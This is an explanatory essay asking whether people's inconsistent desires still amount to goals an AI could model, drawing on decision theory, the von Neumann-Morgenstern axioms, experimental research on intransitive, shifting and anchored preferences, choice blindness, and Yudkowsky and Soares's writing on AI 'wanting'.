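# Do inconsistent human desires still amount to goals that AI designers can model?

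## The argument that inconsistent desires still amount to goals

AI designers often describe both people and AI systems as pursuing goals. This description is useful because if a person has goals, an AI system can in principle work out what they are and help her reach them, and researchers can ask whether a machine's goals agree with hers. But human desires fit the description badly, because people want things that conflict, change their minds, and often do not know why they act. Many writers on AI reply that people still steer their lives toward some outcomes and away from others, and that this is enough for talk of goals to make sense.

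Ruth, an invented but ordinary example, is a dispatcher at a bus company. She wants to save for a flat but spends a good part of each month's savings on takeaway food. She wants to stop smoking, and she also wants a cigarette. She longed to live abroad when she was twenty-five, but the idea bores her at thirty-five. She says she studies accountancy in the evenings for the salary. Her friends suspect it has more to do with her sister, who is an accountant, and Ruth would be offended to hear it. Yet anyone who followed her for ten years would see a direction in her choices, even though she still smokes. When the college cancelled her course, she found another across town, and when her rota changed, she swapped shifts to keep Tuesdays free. She has moved twice, each time nearer to her mother.

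*Human wanting* (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about AI safety, lists more than thirty ways in which human wants vary, and Ruth's wants would fit many of them. Some wants are logically inconsistent, like wanting both the highest status and the company of people who outrank you. Some change, and some are wants that people don't notice they have. For example, a man can want to mock a rival without thinking of himself as a mocker. Others are partial, as when a person wants freedom of speech without having any preference about the Andromeda galaxy next century.

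A motive here means any state, conscious or not, that pushes a person toward or away from some kind of outcome. Ruth's craving for a cigarette is a motive, and so is her rivalry with her sister, if her friends are right. Her goal-system consists of her motives and whatever settles conflicts among them and turns them into action.

### Preferences, utilities, policies and rewards

A preference is a ranking of two options. Ruth prefers the flat near her mother to the one by the station. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go to preferred outcomes. Bentham and Mill took such numbers to measure pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, typically take them to measure preference. They also extend preferences to gambles, and score an act $A$ by its expected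 utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but encumbered has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function therefore has to capture the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature scales.

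A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in each situation. Ruth's would include "on the way home after a bad shift, buy a pastry". Every agent has a policy, even one that acts at random, so describing an agent's policy implies nothing about whether it has goals. In reinforcement learning, a training method, a program tries actions and a reward function scores each step. Training pushes the program toward a policy that earns a high total score. Researchers who want a machine to help someone like Ruth would like to work backwards, inferring from her policy a reward function that accounts for it.

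### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows about real people

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to specify when an agent's preferences exactly fit a utility function.

- *Completeness.* Of any two options, Ruth prefers one or is indifferent between them. She always has a view.
- *Transitivity.* If she prefers the flat to the accountancy course, and the course to a holiday, she prefers the flat to the holiday.
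- *Continuity.* With the same ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between the flat and the holiday is exactly as good to her as the course for certain.
- *Independence.* If she prefers the flat to the course, she also prefers a coin toss between the flat and a bicycle to a coin toss between the course and the bicycle. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are coherent. Incomplete preferences break the first axiom because they leave some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has coherent preferences if and only if she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility under some utility function. Their proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the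 probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as that outcome. If Ruth is indifferent between the course and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the flat and a 30 percent chance of the holiday, the course has a utility of 0.7.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representation theorems yield a utility function only for agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, so anyone who applies the theorems to actual people has to say whether their preferences do. Many experiments have studied this question, and people's preferences often seem not to satisfy the axioms. People give in to temptation when they know it is against their interest, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

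Even when someone satisfies the axioms, the theorem does not determine her actual state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences, meaning his dispositions to act. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old utilities, although they no longer describe anything in his head. One can object that psychology rules out such a bizarre case, but that objection relies on an assumption about how desires connect to action that is not part of the mathematics.

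The opposite error matters more for Ruth. If she breaks even one axiom, no utility function reproduces all of her preferences, but it doesn't follow that she pursues nothing. A single circle in her ranking of holiday resorts would put her outside the theorem, but it would not change anything about her evening classes. The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a more extreme example. He wears a device with a dial running from 0 to 1,000. Each notch adds a shock too small to notice and earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial down. He prefers every next notch to the one before, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, which is agony. No utility function fits those preferences, but he obviously wants money and wants to avoid pain.

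### The argument premise by premise

Writers on AI tend to assert parts of the argument from steering to goals and leave the rest implicit. As a reconstruction, it runs like this:

1. A person's motives conflict.
2. To act at all, she has to settle those conflicts somehow, deliberately or not.
3. The way she settles them favours certain outcomes across many different situations.
4. An observer can model anything that favours certain outcomes across many situations as pursuing goals.
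5. So inconsistency alone does not rule out modelling her by her goals.

Few people dispute that motives conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns against building superintelligent machines, attribute the conflict to evolution. In an online supplement to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that natural selection could far more easily find genes that tied pleasure to the taste of sugar than genes that tied it to a concept of nutrition. Many other pressures worked in the same piecemeal way, and the result is "a complicated mess of contradictory urges". Evolution could in theory have given people one overriding drive to have descendants, with hot meals and sharp axes as means to it, but it gave them a separate desire for hot meals.

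People settle these conflicts almost by definition. On Sunday afternoon, Ruth either takes the train to her mother's or does not. If she is still in bed, undecided, when the last train leaves, she has settled the conflict by not going.

The argument also depends on a separate premise, that the settlement favours certain outcomes. An agent can resolve every conflict without making progress towards any particular outcome. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a machine that always picks the first available option in alphabetical order. It never hesitates, but its actions cancel out instead of reinforcing each other. Opinions differ on the factual question of whether people are more like this machine or more like an agent that pursues particular outcomes. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who thinks AI researchers worry too much about machines that pursue one goal with perfect consistency,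 calls humans "a hot mess" whose objectives change over time and whose behaviour undermines itself. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, grant that some individuals give up at the first sign of adversity, but reply that tenacious people and institutions drive humanity's large achievements in science and engineering. Both descriptions fit Ruth, who is inconsistent about smoking but persists with her evening classes. Her case suggests that the premise holds for some parts of a life and fails for others.

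The argument that steady steering amounts to having goals relies on a minimal definition of a goal. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a rock rolling downhill does not behave as if it wanted to be lower, but that an object would if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down. A thermostat meets this standard to a small degree, since it holds a house between two temperatures through a fair range of weather. An animal that gives up a failing routine and tries something new meets it somewhat more. On this view, goal-directedness is the tendency of behaviour to keep heading for an outcome when circumstances and obstacles change, and it comes in degrees. There are several rival tests for how much of it an agent needs to count as having a goal.

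The argument shows that inconsistent desires alone don't prove that a person has no goals to model. It doesn't show that every agent can be described by goals, and the alphabetical machine still can't be.

### Prediction, identification and service

Three quite different claims tend to travel together under the statement that people have goals.

The predictive claim is that attributing goals to an inconsistent agent predicts its behaviour well. Suppose Ruth's new college closes as well. An observer who attributes to her the goal of qualifying as an accountant expects her to look for a third course, while one who only extrapolates her habits has no reason to expect this. The goal model is useful if it makes the better prediction often enough in new circumstances, and it need not describe her psychology accurately. The economists Dekel and Lipman hold that positive decision theory, which describes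 choices rather than prescribing them, aims at prediction and understanding. A model of Ruth that gets a few of her choices wrong can still predict and explain much of what she does.

The identification claim is that an observer can work out which goals an agent has. Accurate predictions are not enough for this, because different goals can predict the same behaviour. "She wants the salary" and "she wants to beat her sister" both predict that Ruth will look for a third course, and their predictions may not differ until her sister leaves the profession. Her smoking is even harder to interpret, because every cigarette she has lit fits either a strong desire to smoke or a strong desire to stop combined with poor self-control. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs an assumption about how her choices relate to her desires. A common one is noisy rationality, which means that an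 agent chooses better options more often, with random errors. Random errors would not all favour smoking for ten years, so under this assumption Ruth likes smoking more than she would like having stopped. That may be true, but it follows from the assumption and not from her behaviour alone.

The further, normative claim is that a designer should serve the goals identified this way. Even if the friends are right about the sister, it is not obvious that an AI assistant ought to help Ruth win a contest she would be ashamed to discover she was in. *Human wanting* describes a similar case, in which someone wants to avoid talking to people but does not want to have that desire. Knowing what moves a person does not settle which of those motives deserve help. To decide that, a designer needs a view about value. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same distinction in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*.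 Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but they do not think this obliges people to have as many descendants as possible.

A shopping app shows how easily its makers can go from predicting what someone will do to assuming they should serve what she wants. The app's records show that Ruth buys a pastry after a bad shift, which is good evidence that it can predict her behavior. If its makers say the pastry is what she really wants, they are making a claim that the records alone cannot support. If they therefore send her a discount at the end of every bad shift, they are also assuming that they ought to serve this want.

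### "Goal systems" in AI writing since 1998

People speculating about advanced AI were using the phrase "goal system" by the late 1990s. In a December 1998 mailing-list thread on AI and morality, one participant, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, observed that many existing programs used conflicting goal systems and left an executive module to resolve the conflicts. Another, Billy Brown, answered that humans pick goals by logic at some times and by emotion or impulse at others, and that an AI would do better with many mechanisms for suggesting goals and a single one for selecting them. Hanson (1998) saw no obvious reason either to copy the human arrangement or to avoid it.

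Yudkowsky did see one. Humans, wrote Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, have "many conflicting goal systems, overlapping where they shouldn't and unlinked where they should", and he would want an extremely good reason before giving an AI more than one. He had no objection to an AI with several goals. His worry was several separate systems for having them, along with the stress that people feel when theirs collide. (By the definition given earlier Ruth has one goal-system, a disorderly one; Yudkowsky was using the term for its parts.)

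Ten weeks later, Yudkowsky (1999) reversed his view of goal systems. In *Re: Posthuman mind control*, he called them "non-essential artifacts" of human minds and guessed that superintelligent machines would have none. By 2001 he had changed his mind again. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he stated that any real-world AI would use goal-oriented cognition, meaning that a mind holds an image of the world as it is and an image of the world as desired, and picks actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. He separated this from goal-oriented behaviour, which only requires that the agent steer the world toward some describable set of states, as a thermostat does. He thought people do both, but he called the human case a "godawful mess" in which he could find no single level of the mind that holds the ultimate goals. They might be a person's declared philosophy, her emotions, or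 pain and pleasure.

In *Learning to Want* (2025), he and Soares use "wanting" in a sense close to the behavioural half of that distinction. An AI wants something, in their sense, if it will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

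In 1998, Yudkowsky treated conflicting goal systems as a human defect that a careful designer would keep out of a machine. His view has changed most on this point. He and Soares now observe that nobody designs the goals of a modern AI system that way. Training reinforces whatever internal mechanisms happen to produce good scores, much as natural selection gave squirrels an urge to bury nuts but no understanding of winter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that a superintelligence trained this way would pass through a stage with many similar shallow drives.

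## How inconsistent human desires are

Psychologists and economists have measured at least four ways in which human desires are inconsistent, and some cast more doubt than others on the idea that a person has goals. A person's preferences are cyclic if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They change over time if she ranks the same two options one way today and the other way next week. They depend on how a choice is presented if two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite rankings. Finally, a motive can affect what she does without her knowing, or while she sincerely gives a different reason.

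Only cyclic preferences directly violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The axioms describe a single ranking, and someone whose preferences vary with the date or the question has several rankings, each of which may be coherent. A person who misunderstands her own motives may also have coherent preferences.

Some desires that seem inconsistent are actually consistent. Ruth wants both savings and takeaway food, but a single utility function can give weight to both, just as economics textbooks model a shopper who wants dozens of goods at once. Preferences can also be incomplete without being inconsistent. Suppose Ruth cannot decide between two flats, and still cannot decide when the rent on one drops by £5 a month. If she had thought the flats equally good, the discount would have settled it, so she has no ranking of the two. An experimenter who makes her choose repeatedly will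 see her pick different flats on different days, and may wrongly conclude that her preferences conflict.

Random error is harder to rule out. People misread prices and press the wrong button, and a few such mistakes can make consistent preferences look circular. But random mistakes tend to go in all directions, so if nearly everyone deviates in the same direction, the cause is probably something else. Several of the studies below rely on this reasoning, although it can be wrong.

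### Preferences that run in circles

An employer can end up with cyclic preferences by following a sensible rule. Suppose she cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two applicants' IQ scores are within 3 points of each other, she prefers the one with more experience. Anna scores 120 and has six years' experience, Ben scores 123 and has four, and Carla scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Anna to Ben and Ben to Carla, because the scores in each pair are only 3 points apart and the first applicant has more experience. But the employer prefers Carla to Anna, because Carla scores 6 points higher.

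In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) built an experiment around this kind of rule. He offered people five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble had a 1/24 higher chance and a 25-cent smaller prize than the one before, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last.

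Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of cyclic preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student picked the bigger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between gambles with neighbouring prizes, yet picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time. Because students sometimes wavered, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, five of them significantly so in statistical tests, and every violation was in the direction he had predicted.

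The students did not know they were doing this. When Tversky explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. One student who saw the record of his own circular choices said he must have made a mistake somewhere. He then agreed that the rule that had produced them was a reasonable way to decide.

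Other researchers cited the study hundreds of times, often as proof that people's preferences are cyclic. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's majority standard can make preferences look cyclic when they are not. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two meeting places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to the alumni center (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays, so her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

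If a person always has some circle-free ranking in mind, though perhaps a different one each time, her choices have to respect a limit. Write $P_{xy}$ for the probability that she chooses $x$ over $y$. Then for any three options

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

The professor's score is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time would score 1.1, which is above the limit, so no mixture of circle-free rankings could produce her choices.

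Tversky's student with the 15 percent exceeds the limit for some sets of three gambles, reaching 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, an excess that large can easily arise by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight students, only one broke the limits significantly, even though Tversky had picked these students because they seemed prone to circles. In a 1985 result that few people noticed, Iverson and Falmagne had already found that, with the right statistical test, only one of the violations was significant even by Tversky's majority standard.

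Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student broke the limits significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did so with the other prizes. The test was reasonably sensitive, as it detected 77 percent of the 1,000 people the researchers simulated with choice probabilities outside the limits.

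In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to this method. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a fresh ranking at random for each choice, and they look only at how often she picks each option. If she keeps the same preferences for a whole session, those percentages can hide cyclic preferences. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on Mondays, and the opposite on Tuesdays. Overall she picks each option in a pair half the time, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1, even though her preferences are cyclic on both days.

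This criticism is fair, but Tversky's finding remains in doubt. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists Birnbaum's own replications, and one by Regenwetter and colleagues, among the failed attempts to reproduce the pattern. However, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis reexamined six replications of the lottery task and found that many individuals violate the majority standard in predictable ways. This is evidence for Tversky's view that people compare gambles one feature at a time, but it is weaker evidence of circular preferences, because the professor violates the same standard.

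Nearly all of these experiments also made people pick one of the two gambles, with no way to answer that they didn't mind or couldn't compare them. Some of the wavering in the data probably comes from indifference or incomplete preferences. On balance, a careful experimenter can perhaps push some people into stable circular preferences, but these seem to be rare.

### Preferences that change between the plan and the day

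Changes over time are much easier to find. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) told 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam that they would return in a week with a free snack, and asked each employee to choose it in advance. The options were fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. When they returned, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice.

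In advance, 99 of the employees chose fruit and 101 chose something unhealthy. On the day, about 70 of the 99 who had chosen fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had been careless or undecided, similar numbers should have switched each way.

Read and van Leeuwen could check whether people had simply failed to foresee how hungry they would be, because they made some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon. Hunger did distort people's plans. Among employees who were going to get their snack just after lunch, when they would be full, 26 percent ordered something unhealthy if they were also asked just after lunch, compared with 44 percent if they were asked when hungry.

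But hunger does not explain the switching. Employees who chose just after lunch both times were in much the same state on both days, and 62 percent of those who had planned on fruit still changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the desire is, since they are feeling it, but they demand self-control only from their future selves. (Many economists model this as hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards available right now get extra weight.)

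The employees' plans still had some bearing on what they chose. Among those who received their snack just after lunch, about 30 percent took fruit if they had also planned just after lunch, compared with about 18 percent if they had planned while hungry. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people stick to their plans more than their changing desires would lead one to expect, but the evidence is tentative because they noticed this pattern only after looking at the results.

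People's broad values tend to stay fairly stable over several years, even when particular desires change. Ruth longed to live abroad at twenty-five and doesn't at thirty-five. If everything she cared about changed like that, it would be hard to speak of her goals for longer than a few months at a time. Psychologists measure broad values with questionnaires that ask people how important things like security, achievement, tradition and helping others are to them. *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 Italians for eight years from about the age of 20. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. In both studies people largely kept their places relative to one another, so that someone who cared more about tradition than her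 peers at the start usually still did at the end. The average importance people gave to each value changed only modestly.

Questionnaires probably overstate people's consistency somewhat. It is easier to keep saying that health matters to you than to keep choosing the apple, and part of what stays constant may be a person's picture of herself. Still, the two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the same employee can value her health for decades and choose the chocolate bar most afternoons. Ruth's change of heart about living abroad also differs from the switch from apple to chocolate. People whose tastes change permanently need not regret or foresee the change, and they can pursue the new aim as steadily as the old one. By contrast, a person who plans to eat fruit every week and takes chocolate each time is undoing her own plans.

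### Preferences that depend on how the question is put

In the snack experiment, time passed between the two answers. In gambling experiments, people reversed their preferences within about an hour, when only the kind of answer they had to give changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for average winnings of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for average winnings of $3.94.

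The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers had reflected the same values, students would have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put the higher price on the safe bet, and 144 never did.

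Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out whether mere slips could account for this. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and that she sometimes misreports her preference, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which students favoured the safe bet both times, and $d$ the share in which they favoured the long shot both times. Let $b$ be the share in which they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and $c$ the share of opposite reversals. Under these assumptions the error rates cancel out, leaving

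$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

The observed shares were $a$ = 0.085, $b$ = 0.425, $c$ = 0.031 and $d$ = 0.459, which would require $p(1-p)$ to be about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, so slips of this kind cannot explain the results at any error rate.

The reversals persisted when 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The researchers confronted 11 of the 14 students with their answers and described a *money pump* to some of them. A money pump is a series of trades that a person accepts willingly but that leaves her with less money. The experimenter sells the student the long shot at her own high price, swaps it for the safe bet, which she likes better, and buys the safe bet back at her own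 lower price. She is now poorer and has no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change any and insisted that their answers were what they really felt.

This could mean that people have cyclic preferences after all. A student might prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, in which case her prices would accurately reflect her preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this with 184 people, using an 80 percent chance of £12 as the safe bet and a 25 percent chance of £50 as the long shot. They measured how much each bet was worth to each person in two ways. First, they had each person choose repeatedly between the bet and various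 sure sums, and found the sum she was as likely to choose as the bet. Second, they asked her to state the bet's value directly, using a slider on a screen.

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices, only 13 people had values that conflicted with their preferred bet, compared with 118 when people stated the values directly. The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when inferred and £18.32 when stated. Eighty-five people said that the long shot was worth more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and then chose the safe bet on all eight occasions. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had similarly concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that people overprice long shots and that violations of transitivity can't account for the reversals. People probably overprice long shots because, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested, they start from the prize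 when they have to name a price and don't come down far enough to allow for the poor odds.

Loomes and Pogrebna also warn about the argument that errors go in all directions. They describe 100 imaginary people who share the same circle-free tendencies but whose choices vary at random around them. If the experimenter offers a sure sum that most of them prefer to either bet, about 12 will show a circle in one direction and only two or three in the other. Noise can therefore produce a result that lopsided. The split of 117 to 1 that they found for directly stated values is much harder to explain as noise.

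People's choices between bets mostly agree with each other, but they don't agree with the prices the same people name for those bets. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to treat the choices as the real preferences and the prices as mistakes, because both kinds of answer vary at random, which makes it hard to argue that either one reveals what a person truly prefers.

### Consistent answers without a prior preference

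People may also have no preference until someone asks for one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay, knowing that her answers could lead to a real sale. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

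Yet the students ranked the items consistently. More than 95 percent of them valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which things they liked more, even though they seemed not to know what anything was worth to them in dollars.

To rule out the possibility that participants just lacked information about keyboards, Ariely and colleagues used a product that people could sample in full, a high-pitched scream played through headphones for 30 seconds. After playing it, they asked some of 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All of the participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for screams of different lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

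Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first answer fixes a point within it. In their example, a shopper would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Her number ends in 25, and for whatever reason she agrees to buy the ordinary bottle at $25. She then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25, and if she remembers this answer, all her later answers will be consistent with one another. Had her number ended in 12, she could have given a lower but equally consistent set of prices.

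Consistency therefore does not prove a prior preference. Someone who remembers her past choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever led to her first choice. A researcher who only checks her answers against each other will get the same result whether they come from a lifelong love of wine or from two digits on a card. To tell the difference, he has to compare people with different starting points, as the experiment did. The economist Gary Becker had argued in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from everything they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose. Even a downward-sloping demand curve, then, doesn't show that anyone has preferences.

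The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a considerably smaller effect than the original. So it would be rash to conclude that an irrelevant number will usually make people pay three times as much. The argument about consistency still holds, because it requires only that memory and a wish to be consistent could have produced the orderly answers.

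The students with the keyboards at least agreed on which product was better. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports more arbitrary cases, in which people had no settled view of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. In these cases, the person is unfamiliar with the thing and has little reason to care about it. Nobody has shown that an irrelevant number could make Ruth indifferent to whether her mother lives or dies, and it seems very unlikely that it could.

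### Motives that people do not know about

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead.

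People noticed the switch straight away in only about 13 percent of these trials. Including everyone who voiced a suspicion afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. The others explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a specific but invented explanation for a choice, because the feature they mention cannot have caused it. It doesn't show that people have no preferences between faces, let alone that a hidden motive drove the choice. Little depended on the choice, and someone who finds two strangers about equally attractive has little to remember. People would notice a swap that mattered more to them, such as being handed the wrong baby.

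To look for motives that people have but don't report, psychologists often use a storytelling test. They show someone a picture, say of two people in a workshop, ask her to write a story about it, and count how often she brings in themes of achievement, friendship or power. They take these counts to measure *implicit motives*, which she may not be aware of, and compare them with her answers to a questionnaire about her motives. A meta-analysis by Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) combined 56 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the desire for close relationships) and 0.04 for power, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

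One interpretation of the weak correlation is that people have two largely separate sets of motives and know about only one. Ruth, for example, might score high on rivalry in her stories and low on the questionnaire. Another is that the storytelling test is unreliable, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure. But unreliability can explain only part of the gap. If each measure had a reliability of only 0.6, a correlation of 0.14 would imply a true correlation of about 0.14/0.6, or 0.23, which is still weak. The stories and the questionnaires may also measure different things, such as what someone enjoys thinking about and what she has decided to pursue. In that case, a low score on one wouldn't show that she was unaware of what the other measures.

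Some of the most famous findings about unconscious goals have not replicated well. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) reported that people who had seen words like "win" and "achieve" in a puzzle did better on later puzzles, apparently because the words had triggered a goal without their noticing. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated two of these experiments and did not find the effect, as they reported in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. An older and even better-known study by Bargh and two co-workers had found that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated that study, timing the walkers with infrared sensors, and found no such effect. In a second experiment, the effect appeared only when they had led the experimenters to expect slow walking.

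Some evidence still supports this line of research. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten et al., 2016) combined 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or a goal, and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation on what they did next. The effect was stronger when people valued the goal. However, the average is only as reliable as the published studies behind it, and direct replications like that of Harris and colleagues are harder to dismiss. There is much better evidence that people often don't know why they chose something than that a stray word can give them a goal.

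### Measuring the size of the inconsistency

The studies so far mostly count inconsistent people or inconsistent answers. Neither count measures how serious an inconsistency is, though it could waste a penny of a shopper's money or half her wages. Economists can measure this using the idea of *revealed preference*. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she prefers the one she bought.

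Suppose an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2, and Ruth spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next week an apple costs £2 and a loaf £1, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In the first week she could have had the second basket for £8, since 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. She turned it down, which revealed that she preferred the first basket. But in the second week the first basket would also have cost £8, and she turned that down too. Her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other, which is a contradiction.

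How bad is it? The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an answer, the *efficiency index*. An observer counts a basket as turned down only if it would have cost no more than some fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and then lowers $e$ from 1 until the contradictions disappear. In symbols, if she bought basket $x$ at prices $p$, she reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$ only if

$$e \,(p \cdot x) \ge p \cdot y$$

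where $p \cdot x$ is the cost of $x$ at those prices, and the preference is strict if the left side is larger. For Ruth the alternative cost £8 out of £10 each time. At any $e$ above 0.8 she strictly prefers each basket to the other. At 0.8 the two sides are equal, so she no longer strictly prefers either and the contradiction is gone. Her index is 0.8. Loosely speaking, her choices look like those of someone who has a consistent goal but may waste up to a fifth of her budget in pursuing it.

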